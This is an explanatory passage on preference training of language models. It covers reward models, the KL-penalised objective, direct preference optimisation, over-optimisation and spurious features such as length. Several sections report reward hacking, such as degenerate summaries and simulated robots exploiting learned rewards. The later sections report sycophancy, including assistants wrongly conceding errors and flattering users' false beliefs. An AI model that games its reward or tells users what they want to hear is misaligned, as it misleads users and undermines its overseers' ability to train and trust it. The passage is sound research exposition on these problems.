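Predicting text well requires a network to pick up on a great many traits, such as whether a passage is sympathetic, whether it answers the question and what language it is in. The pretrained network therefore already supplies the concepts, and the labels mainly determine how much weight each one gets. If labellers often prefer sympathetic replies to people with presentations, training puts more weight on whatever in h corresponds to sympathy. A sympathetic reply about a lost dog then scores higher too, although nobody has compared any replies about dogs. (If the labellers' choices also happened to go with length, the weight may end up there instead.)

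In the four-dataset experiment, Pukdee and colleagues left the network, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unchanged and trained only w. Training on 10,000 pairs was enough to reach 82% accuracy, which means that h already contained the relevant distinctions. This figure may overstate how well the method works, because the reward model that supplied the test labels was built on the same Llama model.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that preferences can carry over between very different subjects. The team trained reward models on pairs of answers from public forums, treating the answer with more net upvotes as preferred. They tested the models on users' votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. A model trained on all kinds of Stack Exchange questions predicted 62.8% of the votes, and one trained only on Stack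 Exchange's mathematics board predicted 62.9%.

So people who vote on proofs seem to reward something that people also want from a chatbot. We can't tell from this result what that is, and 63% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from forums. With more data, the models became steadily better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger ones became better at recognising correct ones, but there was no clear improvement on tests of subjective preference. One reason may be that the models became more neutral about style, while some of those tests favour long or elaborate answers.

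### What the pretrained model brings with it

If the labels only reweight concepts that the network already has, two networks may learn different preferences from the same labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

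The researchers repeated the test with ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions. The preference must therefore come at least partly from pretraining.

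To see whether labels could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to reduce the difference substantially. The same amount didn't close the gap between either model and a third built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original network.

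Connectivity probably explains this, though Christian and colleagues didn't test it. Preference datasets contain few pairs that compare freedom with love while keeping everything else equal. Many ways of scoring these words therefore fit the labels, which provide little training signal to move the network away from where it started. Scoring one-word answers to a strange question is also an unusual use of a reward model, so the effect on ordinary advice could be smaller. However, the earlier work that introduced the method found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers.

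The choice of pretrained model also affects a reward model's accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 models on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Within each size range, the best model scored 3% to 14% higher than the Llama model most developers were using.

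Ahrabian and colleagues also compared reward models built on versions of one model from successive stages of its training. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B after pretraining alone scored 72.9. The one built on the version from Tülu 3's first stage, which had also learned to imitate good responses, scored 84.2. The score fell to 81.6 with the next version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (a way of training the policy on comparison labels without a reward model). The researchers suggest that this later training slightly damages other abilities, but they had few models to check this on.

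Some of what a reward model needs is hard to learn from labels. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judged mathematics better than ones built on Llama models ten times the size, whichever preference data they used. Qwen was already good at maths, and a network that can't tell which solution is correct has trouble learning from a label that marks it as better.

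### How well reward models predict people's choices

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out labels, which are not used in training. The model scores both responses in each comparison, and its prediction counts as correct if the response the person chose has the higher score.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report how often reward models predicted votes from Chatbot Arena. Eight earlier open models, some with 70 billion parameters, predicted between 59% and 64% of the votes. The best of the new models reached 79.8% with 8 billion parameters. It used the same Bradley-Terry loss as before, so the improvement came mainly from the data. The team gathered about 40 million pairs from public sources, and people checked a small part of them. AI models then checked many of the others, using the human-checked pairs as examples. The team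 trained the new models on 26 million pairs that passed the checks. For the best model, they also used the rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

Careful human checking of comparison labels was especially valuable. In one experiment, it raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each pair, a search engine and AI assistants. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement over the model the team had started with.

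Accuracy still depended on the pretrained model. After training on the same 26 million pairs, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B correctly predicted 77.3% of the Arena votes, compared with 70.6% for the one built on Qwen3 8B.

More recent figures vary with the subject and the model. *DualEval* (2026) tested a public reward model and a private one on a few hundred pairs of answers where people's votes had produced a clear winner. The public model picked the winner in 57% of coding pairs, 71% of maths pairs and 60% of pairs for general requests. The private model did so in 74%, 88% and 74%, respectively.

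A perfect reward model wouldn't score 100% on such tests, because people disagree. When the true scores of two responses differ by 1, even exact scores predict only 73% of individual choices. If every pair has one right answer, the rate of agreement among OpenAI's labellers implies that each of them finds it 84% of the time. A model that always chose that answer would then match 84% of their labels. Nobody has a comparable figure for the Arena voters here, so it is hard to tell how far a model could improve on 79.8%.

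*TASTE* (2026) is a dataset in which panels of five designers compared AI-generated graphics. On average, 74% of the designers sided with their panel's majority. The researchers calculated that a model would reach about 77% accuracy if it got every clear case right and guessed on the divided ones. They advise treating accuracy above 78% on that data as a probable sign of error, such as test answers leaking into the training set.

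## How training on the scores changes the language model

A developer with a reward model can get better answers from a chatbot without changing it. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The method uses only the order of the scores, so their arbitrary zero point doesn't matter. Its drawback is that the language model must write N responses for each one the user reads. Training the language model to write high-scoring responses takes more computation at the start, but afterwards each prompt needs only one response.

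### Reward minus a penalty

The usual goal of this training is the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts and the policy's responses to them. π_ref is the reference model, usually the model that has just been trained to imitate good responses, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. For one prompt, the divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It grows when the policy often generates responses that the reference model would rarely generate.

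The weight β sets how much reward is subtracted as the model moves away from the reference model. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses β × ln 10, which is 0.23 points of reward if β is 0.1. Best-of-N selection has no β, but it also departs from the reference model, by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

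Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, and it makes the policy less likely to produce only one kind of high-scoring response.

### The ideal policy

This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the bracket equals −β log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))). The quantities π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) would be probabilities, except that they add up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z gives a proper policy:

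π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

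Suppose the reference model answers the panicking presenter with either the warm reply or the blunt one, each half the time, and the warm reply scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the warm reply 73% of the time, which is also the share of labellers who would choose it. With β at 0.5, it writes the warm reply 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of the warm reply are about 22,000 to 1, even though 27% of labellers would choose the blunt one.

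The formula also means that training cannot introduce a response the reference model would never write, because that response's probability stays at zero however high its score. Preference training makes some of the responses a model can already write more likely. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes it as a way to "unlock" capabilities that were hard to bring out with prompts alone, and notes that the training took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining.

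### One round of training

Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Developers approach it by trial and error, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, outlines the parts of a round, which go together like this:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the software subtracts the penalty β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).
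3. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. The software compares this with the reward that the response actually earned.
4. If a response did better than expected, an update makes its tokens more likely in that context. If it did worse, the update makes them less likely. PPO limits how much one round can change these probabilities.

The next round begins with the slightly altered policy. Stiennon and colleagues ran a million of these write-and-score episodes. Training their 6.7-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days.

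Labellers take no part in this training. The reward model gives one score for the whole response, so a single update can't separate the effect of a sympathetic opening from that of the advice. Those effects can be separated only over many responses. If responses with sympathetic openings regularly score higher than expected when users are anxious and lower than expected when they want a train timetable, the policy learns to open with sympathy in the first case and not in the second. Nobody has to write down where sympathy is out of place, provided that the reward model's scores reflect it.

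### Training on the labels directly

Reinforcement learning is expensive and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the formula for the ideal policy and solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

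Any policy is therefore ideal for some set of scores, and we can read those scores off the policy. Apart from the last term, a response's score is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes it than the reference model does. The last term is the one nobody can compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so the term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

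−log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

where each probability is conditional on the prompt. To compute this loss, a developer needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to two responses already in the dataset. Ordinary training can then adjust the policy to reduce it. There is no separate reward model, because the policy itself now plays that role.

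Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the chosen response is 50% for every pair. With β at 0.1, that chance reaches 73% once the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's has grown 22,000-fold. For two responses of 100 tokens each, this only requires making the chosen tokens about 5% more likely and the rejected ones about 5% less likely. As with a reward model, labels that contradict the current scores have the most effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

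In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue. But DPO learns from the same labels and makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption about them, so when no set of scores fits the labels exactly, no policy can fit them exactly under DPO's loss either. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, observe that DPO removes the risk of a reward model misjudging unfamiliar responses but keeps this assumption.

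A weakness of DPO is that it doesn't use the responses the policy currently writes. Its loss depends on the relative probability of two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, and in practice this often happens. The lost probability goes to other responses, which nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning would sample some of those responses and at least score them with the reward model. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that methods using a fixed dataset need the data to cover the responses of every policy that training might consider, whereas reinforcement learning needs the data to cover only those of the best policy.

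### Summaries and instructions

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this training can teach a model a preference that nobody could write as a formula. They used about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. They trained one group of models to imitate these summaries, and trained another group further by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on about 65,000 comparisons. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the Reddit users' own.

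In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training to the post authors' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate, and 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model with preference training. Labellers tended to like longer summaries, and the models had learned to fill the space allowed, but correcting for length lowered the 70% only to 65%. Labellers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries a perfect overall rating 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the post authors. The largest improvement was in how much of the important information a summary covered.

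The preference carried over to a task without any labels. The models had learned to summarise Reddit posts, but on news articles the largest did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. OpenAI reports that, at equal length, labellers rated its summaries above the official ones that came with the articles. The official summaries were a weak standard, since labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to them.

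These results don't show that comparisons teach more than demonstrations. The imitation models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a set of good summaries as expensive as the comparisons. The labellers had also received detailed guidance on what makes a good summary.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to almost anything a customer might ask. They used it to train InstructGPT from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and tested the results on prompts from customers whose data they hadn't used in training. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times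 its size.

GPT-3 had neither kind of further training, so these figures partly reflect the effect of imitation. But labellers also preferred the final models to versions trained only to imitate. When a task required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Two of the tests concerned people and tasks outside the training data. Labellers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, and reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted those of others well. However, the new labellers came from the same suppliers, and OpenAI warned that these results don't guarantee a match with the preferences of any wider group. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although its training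 data contained very little of either. Ouyang and colleagues showed this only through selected examples, but it suggests that the models had learned something as general as doing what the user asks.

GPT-3 is obsolete, but newer work supports the same conclusion. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) replaced the labellers with a 70-billion-parameter reward model whose preferences they could measure exactly. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, but not on its scores. They then used the small models to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and scored the selections with the large model. The more choices a small model had been trained on, the higher its best selections scored. This remained true when the researchers randomly reversed a third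 of the labels.

A network may learn another network's preferences more easily than a person's, and these policies came from selection, without further training. But in the 2025 experiment with GPT-4o as the labeller, reinforcement learning did transfer a preference when the pairs were varied enough.

The returns to more labels shrink quickly. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. By that rule, matching the improvement gained from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, growth with log M fitted almost equally well, and the total under that rule would be 150 million.

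### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of stronger optimisation by training policies with a range of values for β against an earlier version of their reward model. Labellers at first liked the summaries more as optimisation grew stronger. Beyond a certain point they liked them less, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. One over-optimised policy summarised a 28-year-old's question about taking up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

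This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The formula for the ideal policy shows how it can happen. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model writes the first two 49% of the time each, and the third 2% of the time. The learned score is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature, a trait that labellers didn't value. Only the third response has this feature, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the worst response scores highest.

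| | Chance of the worst response | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the second response to the first. Strong optimisation makes the third response more likely because its score is too high. A test on the reference model's own responses would hardly have revealed this error, since that model rarely produces the third response.

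Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

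Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, counted from its starting level, closely followed

d (a − b d) for best-of-N selection

d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall. The best-of-N curve is a parabola, with its peak at d = a/2b and all the gains gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The learned score, meanwhile, kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

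Larger reward models had a smaller b, which means a later and higher peak. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than guessing. Using four times as many labels gave a substantial improvement, but going over the same labels four times gave none. The larger of two policies didn't over-optimise more than the smaller one.

For quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse as the policy's answers become less like the training data. Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example: longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps giving them higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If each learned score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, average quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly.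 If the noise had as much variance as the true scores, each extra point of score would correspond to half a point of quality on average.

DPO has the same problem even though it uses no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the results. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. When β was small, most models were at their best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated soonest. For DPO, accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy's own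 responses, so a developer can't rely on that accuracy to decide when to stop training.

### How far penalties and fresh labels help

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but Gao and colleagues found that increasing it worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the reference model, policies trained with a KL penalty had no higher gold reward than those trained without one, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty limits the harm a faulty reward can do but doesn't fix the reward. Some recent systems omit the penalty when the reward comes from written rules.

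The penalty also limits what the policy can learn, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes training that favours policies whose reward changes little when they are changed slightly. The reward model should remain accurate for these policies, however far they are from the reference model.

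Aouad and colleagues worked out how much movement a given number of labels can support. In their simplified model, the true scores of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the average, which is why gains grow with the square root of the KL divergence. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels reveal nothing about any others. If a share p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

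σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes the second term, further movement brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many labels raise that limit by only about 2.3. A real reward model can generalise to responses nobody has compared, which this model rules out, yet the predicted dependence on M fitted the experiments closely.

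Developers can also collect new labels on the trained policy's responses, retrain the reward model and resume training the policy, as Anthropic did with its weekly models. The reward model then learns to score unfamiliar responses before the policy can exploit its errors for long. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance d into k such rounds adds b d log k to the gold reward, if each round behaves like the first. Going from one round to two would then add as much reward as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

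Fresh labels correct only the errors that labellers notice. Labellers shown more clips from the same camera angle, for example, would have kept approving of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object. Gao and colleagues' experiments couldn't capture such errors, because they treated the judgements of the model standing in for human labellers as correct by definition.

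## How models learn traits the labellers did not mean to reward

A reward model can learn to reward the wrong trait even when every label is correct. Suppose the preferred response is usually both more accurate and longer. These labels are consistent with a preference for accuracy, length, or both.

If a response's score is a × accuracy + b × length, and the two responses in each pair differ by the same amount d in both traits (in suitable units), then their scores differ by (a + b) × d. A reward model with a = 1 and b = 0 scores only accuracy, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 scores only length, yet both predict every label with the same probability and so have the same loss. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Here only the sum a + b is identifiable, not a or b separately. The difference between the models matters once the policy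 writes a long, inaccurate response, which the first model scores low and the second scores high.

In practice, some accurate responses are short, and labels on pairs that include them can separate a preference for accuracy from a preference for length. But such pairs may be rare. If the differences in two traits have correlation ρ, a developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many labels to estimate the weight on either trait as precisely as if the traits were uncorrelated. That is about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9, and 50 times as many at 0.99.

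Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the effect on pairs from UltraFeedback, which rates each response for truthfulness and for following instructions. They set the labels with a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs with different correlations between the two traits, and tested them on new pairs:

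| Correlation in the training pairs | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary test on held-out labels would not have revealed the problem. The model trained on uncorrelated traits also did about 5 points worse when the correlation in the test pairs was negative, so the correlation in training accounts for only about half of the ten-point gap in the last column. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63.

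### High accuracy, poor behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a policy trains on a reward learned from comparison labels. They call it reward misidentification when a learned reward predicts held-out labels well but leads to poor behaviour. They used simulated robots on three tasks, each with a known true reward. For each task, software labelled 52,326 pairs of movements according to that reward, so the labels contained no human error.

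| Task | Accuracy on held-out labels | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. In those examples, moving the spoon toward the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reinforcement learning itself had worked, since the robot trained on the learned reward scored an average of 277 on it, compared with 124 for the robot that fed people properly.

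The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved its behaviour. Missing information also caused failures. When the researchers left information about the food out of the feeding robot's reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time.

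Simulated mistakes in the labels made behaviour much worse while accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

These reward models were small networks without any pretraining, so their failure rates are weak evidence about chatbots. The remedy of removing irrelevant inputs doesn't carry over either, because a researcher can delete the joint speeds from a robot's short list of sensor readings but can't delete the length or tone of a response and leave the rest.

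### Length

Length was the first spurious feature that researchers studied closely in language models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. One was WebGPT, which contains about 19,600 human comparisons between pairs of answers to open-ended questions. Training on it raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230.

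The researchers sorted the answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores for answers of the same length. The figure was 27% for a dataset of machine-labelled dialogues, and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answers were already close to the length limit before training.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length, which they set above the usual length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one.

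The judges in these contests were language models, which may rate long answers more highly, but length can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers had the starting model write eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens and won more often. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to make its answers longer by being more descriptive.

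People may also want longer answers for the information in them. To test what the labels conveyed besides length, Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model had apparently learned very little apart from length. A form of data augmentation worked better, halving the correlation without reducing accuracy. Changes to the reinforcement learning, such as a larger β or a direct penalty on length, usually produced shorter answers than standard PPO when training worked at all, but the answers were always longer than the starting model's. No single change worked on all three datasets.

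Reward models can also be biased against long answers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained an ordinary reward model on solutions to maths problems and found that it gave longer solutions lower scores. A developer who subtracted points for length out of habit would have made the bias worse.

Recent reward models are also sensitive to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for rewordings that reverse a model's ranking of two responses. GPT-4o replaced the words that most affected the score with synonyms, repeating this until the ranking flipped. Because the search was designed to find flips, its examples show that they exist but not how common they are in ordinary text. The researchers also reversed rankings by adding a warning to the better response that it "may be harmful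 or misleading" and a note to the worse one calling it helpful and safe. This is weaker evidence of a spurious feature, since a person might reasonably mark down an answer with such a warning.

### Agreement with the user

Labellers can also unintentionally reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

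To test whether labels encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 traits, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. A logistic regression on these traits correctly predicted 71.3% of the labellers' choices on held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%.

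All else equal, a single trait changed the chance that labellers preferred a response by up to six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of labellers' choices, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Labellers also favoured truthful responses. The labels therefore reward both truth and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

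Matching the user's views is sometimes appropriate, however. If someone mentions being vegetarian and asks for a recipe, a response without meat suits them better. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

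| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people favoured agreement mainly where it was appropriate, which counts against the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because labellers like flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general, because agreeing and being right usually go together in such data. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, so the labels themselves reward sycophancy.

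Labellers may also fail to notice that a response is false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, selected the best of 4,096 attempts at a persuasive response that agreed with it. Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred a response that corrected the misconception and explained why, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly, and on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response above the explained correction 45% of the time.

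The agreeing response scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Much of that may be due to a preference for detail, since the correction usually scored higher when it included an explanation.

### How training amplifies a trait

Even a slight preference in the labels can have a large effect on the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a formula for the size of this effect. Let g(x, y) measure how strongly a response y to a prompt x shows some trait. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't.

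The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and divides by Z. For a given prompt, the average of g under this policy is therefore

E[g e^(r/β)] / Z, where Z = E[e^(r/β)]

and E stands for the average over the reference model's responses. Before training, the average was E[g], which is the same as E[g] × Z / Z. Subtracting this gives

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

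The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, with all averages again taken under the reference model. It is positive when responses with the trait tend to have larger values of e^(r/β).

This derivation holds whether or not the trait is good. The same formula gives the increase in kindness, accuracy, length and agreement with false beliefs. Training that makes a policy kinder because kind responses score highly will therefore also make it more sycophantic if sycophantic responses do.

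Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing responses score 0.5 while correcting ones score 0. With β at 0.5, the weight e^(r/β) is 2.72 for agreeing responses and 1 for correcting ones. The average weight, Z, is then 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.52, and the covariance between agreement and weight is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.36. Dividing the covariance by Z gives a change of 0.24, so agreement rises from 30% to 54%. With β at 0.1, agreeing responses have a weight of 148 and agreement rises to 98%, even though a score gap of 0.5 means labellers would choose the agreeing response only 62% of the time.

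The trait with the largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' analysis raised a response's chance of winning to 56%. By the same arithmetic, that trait adds 0.24 points to the reward. With β at 0.1, this would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 83% if the responses were otherwise the same. In HH-RLHF, however, truthfulness also adds to the reward, which would usually favour a response that corrects the user.

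The factor 0.3 × 0.7 in the covariance would be smaller if the reference model nearly always gave the same kind of response. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is little to amplify when a model is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes. Strong optimisation can still amplify rare agreement. If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, training with β at 0.5 raises that to 2.7%, while the stronger optimisation with β at 0.1 raises it to 60%.

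Weak optimisation increases agreement if agreeing responses have the higher average score, but under strong optimisation a few very high-scoring responses can determine the result. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 99% of correcting responses score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Agreement rises from 30% to 49% with β at 1, but with β at 0.1, where optimisation is stronger, it falls almost to zero because the policy writes almost only the corrections that score 3.

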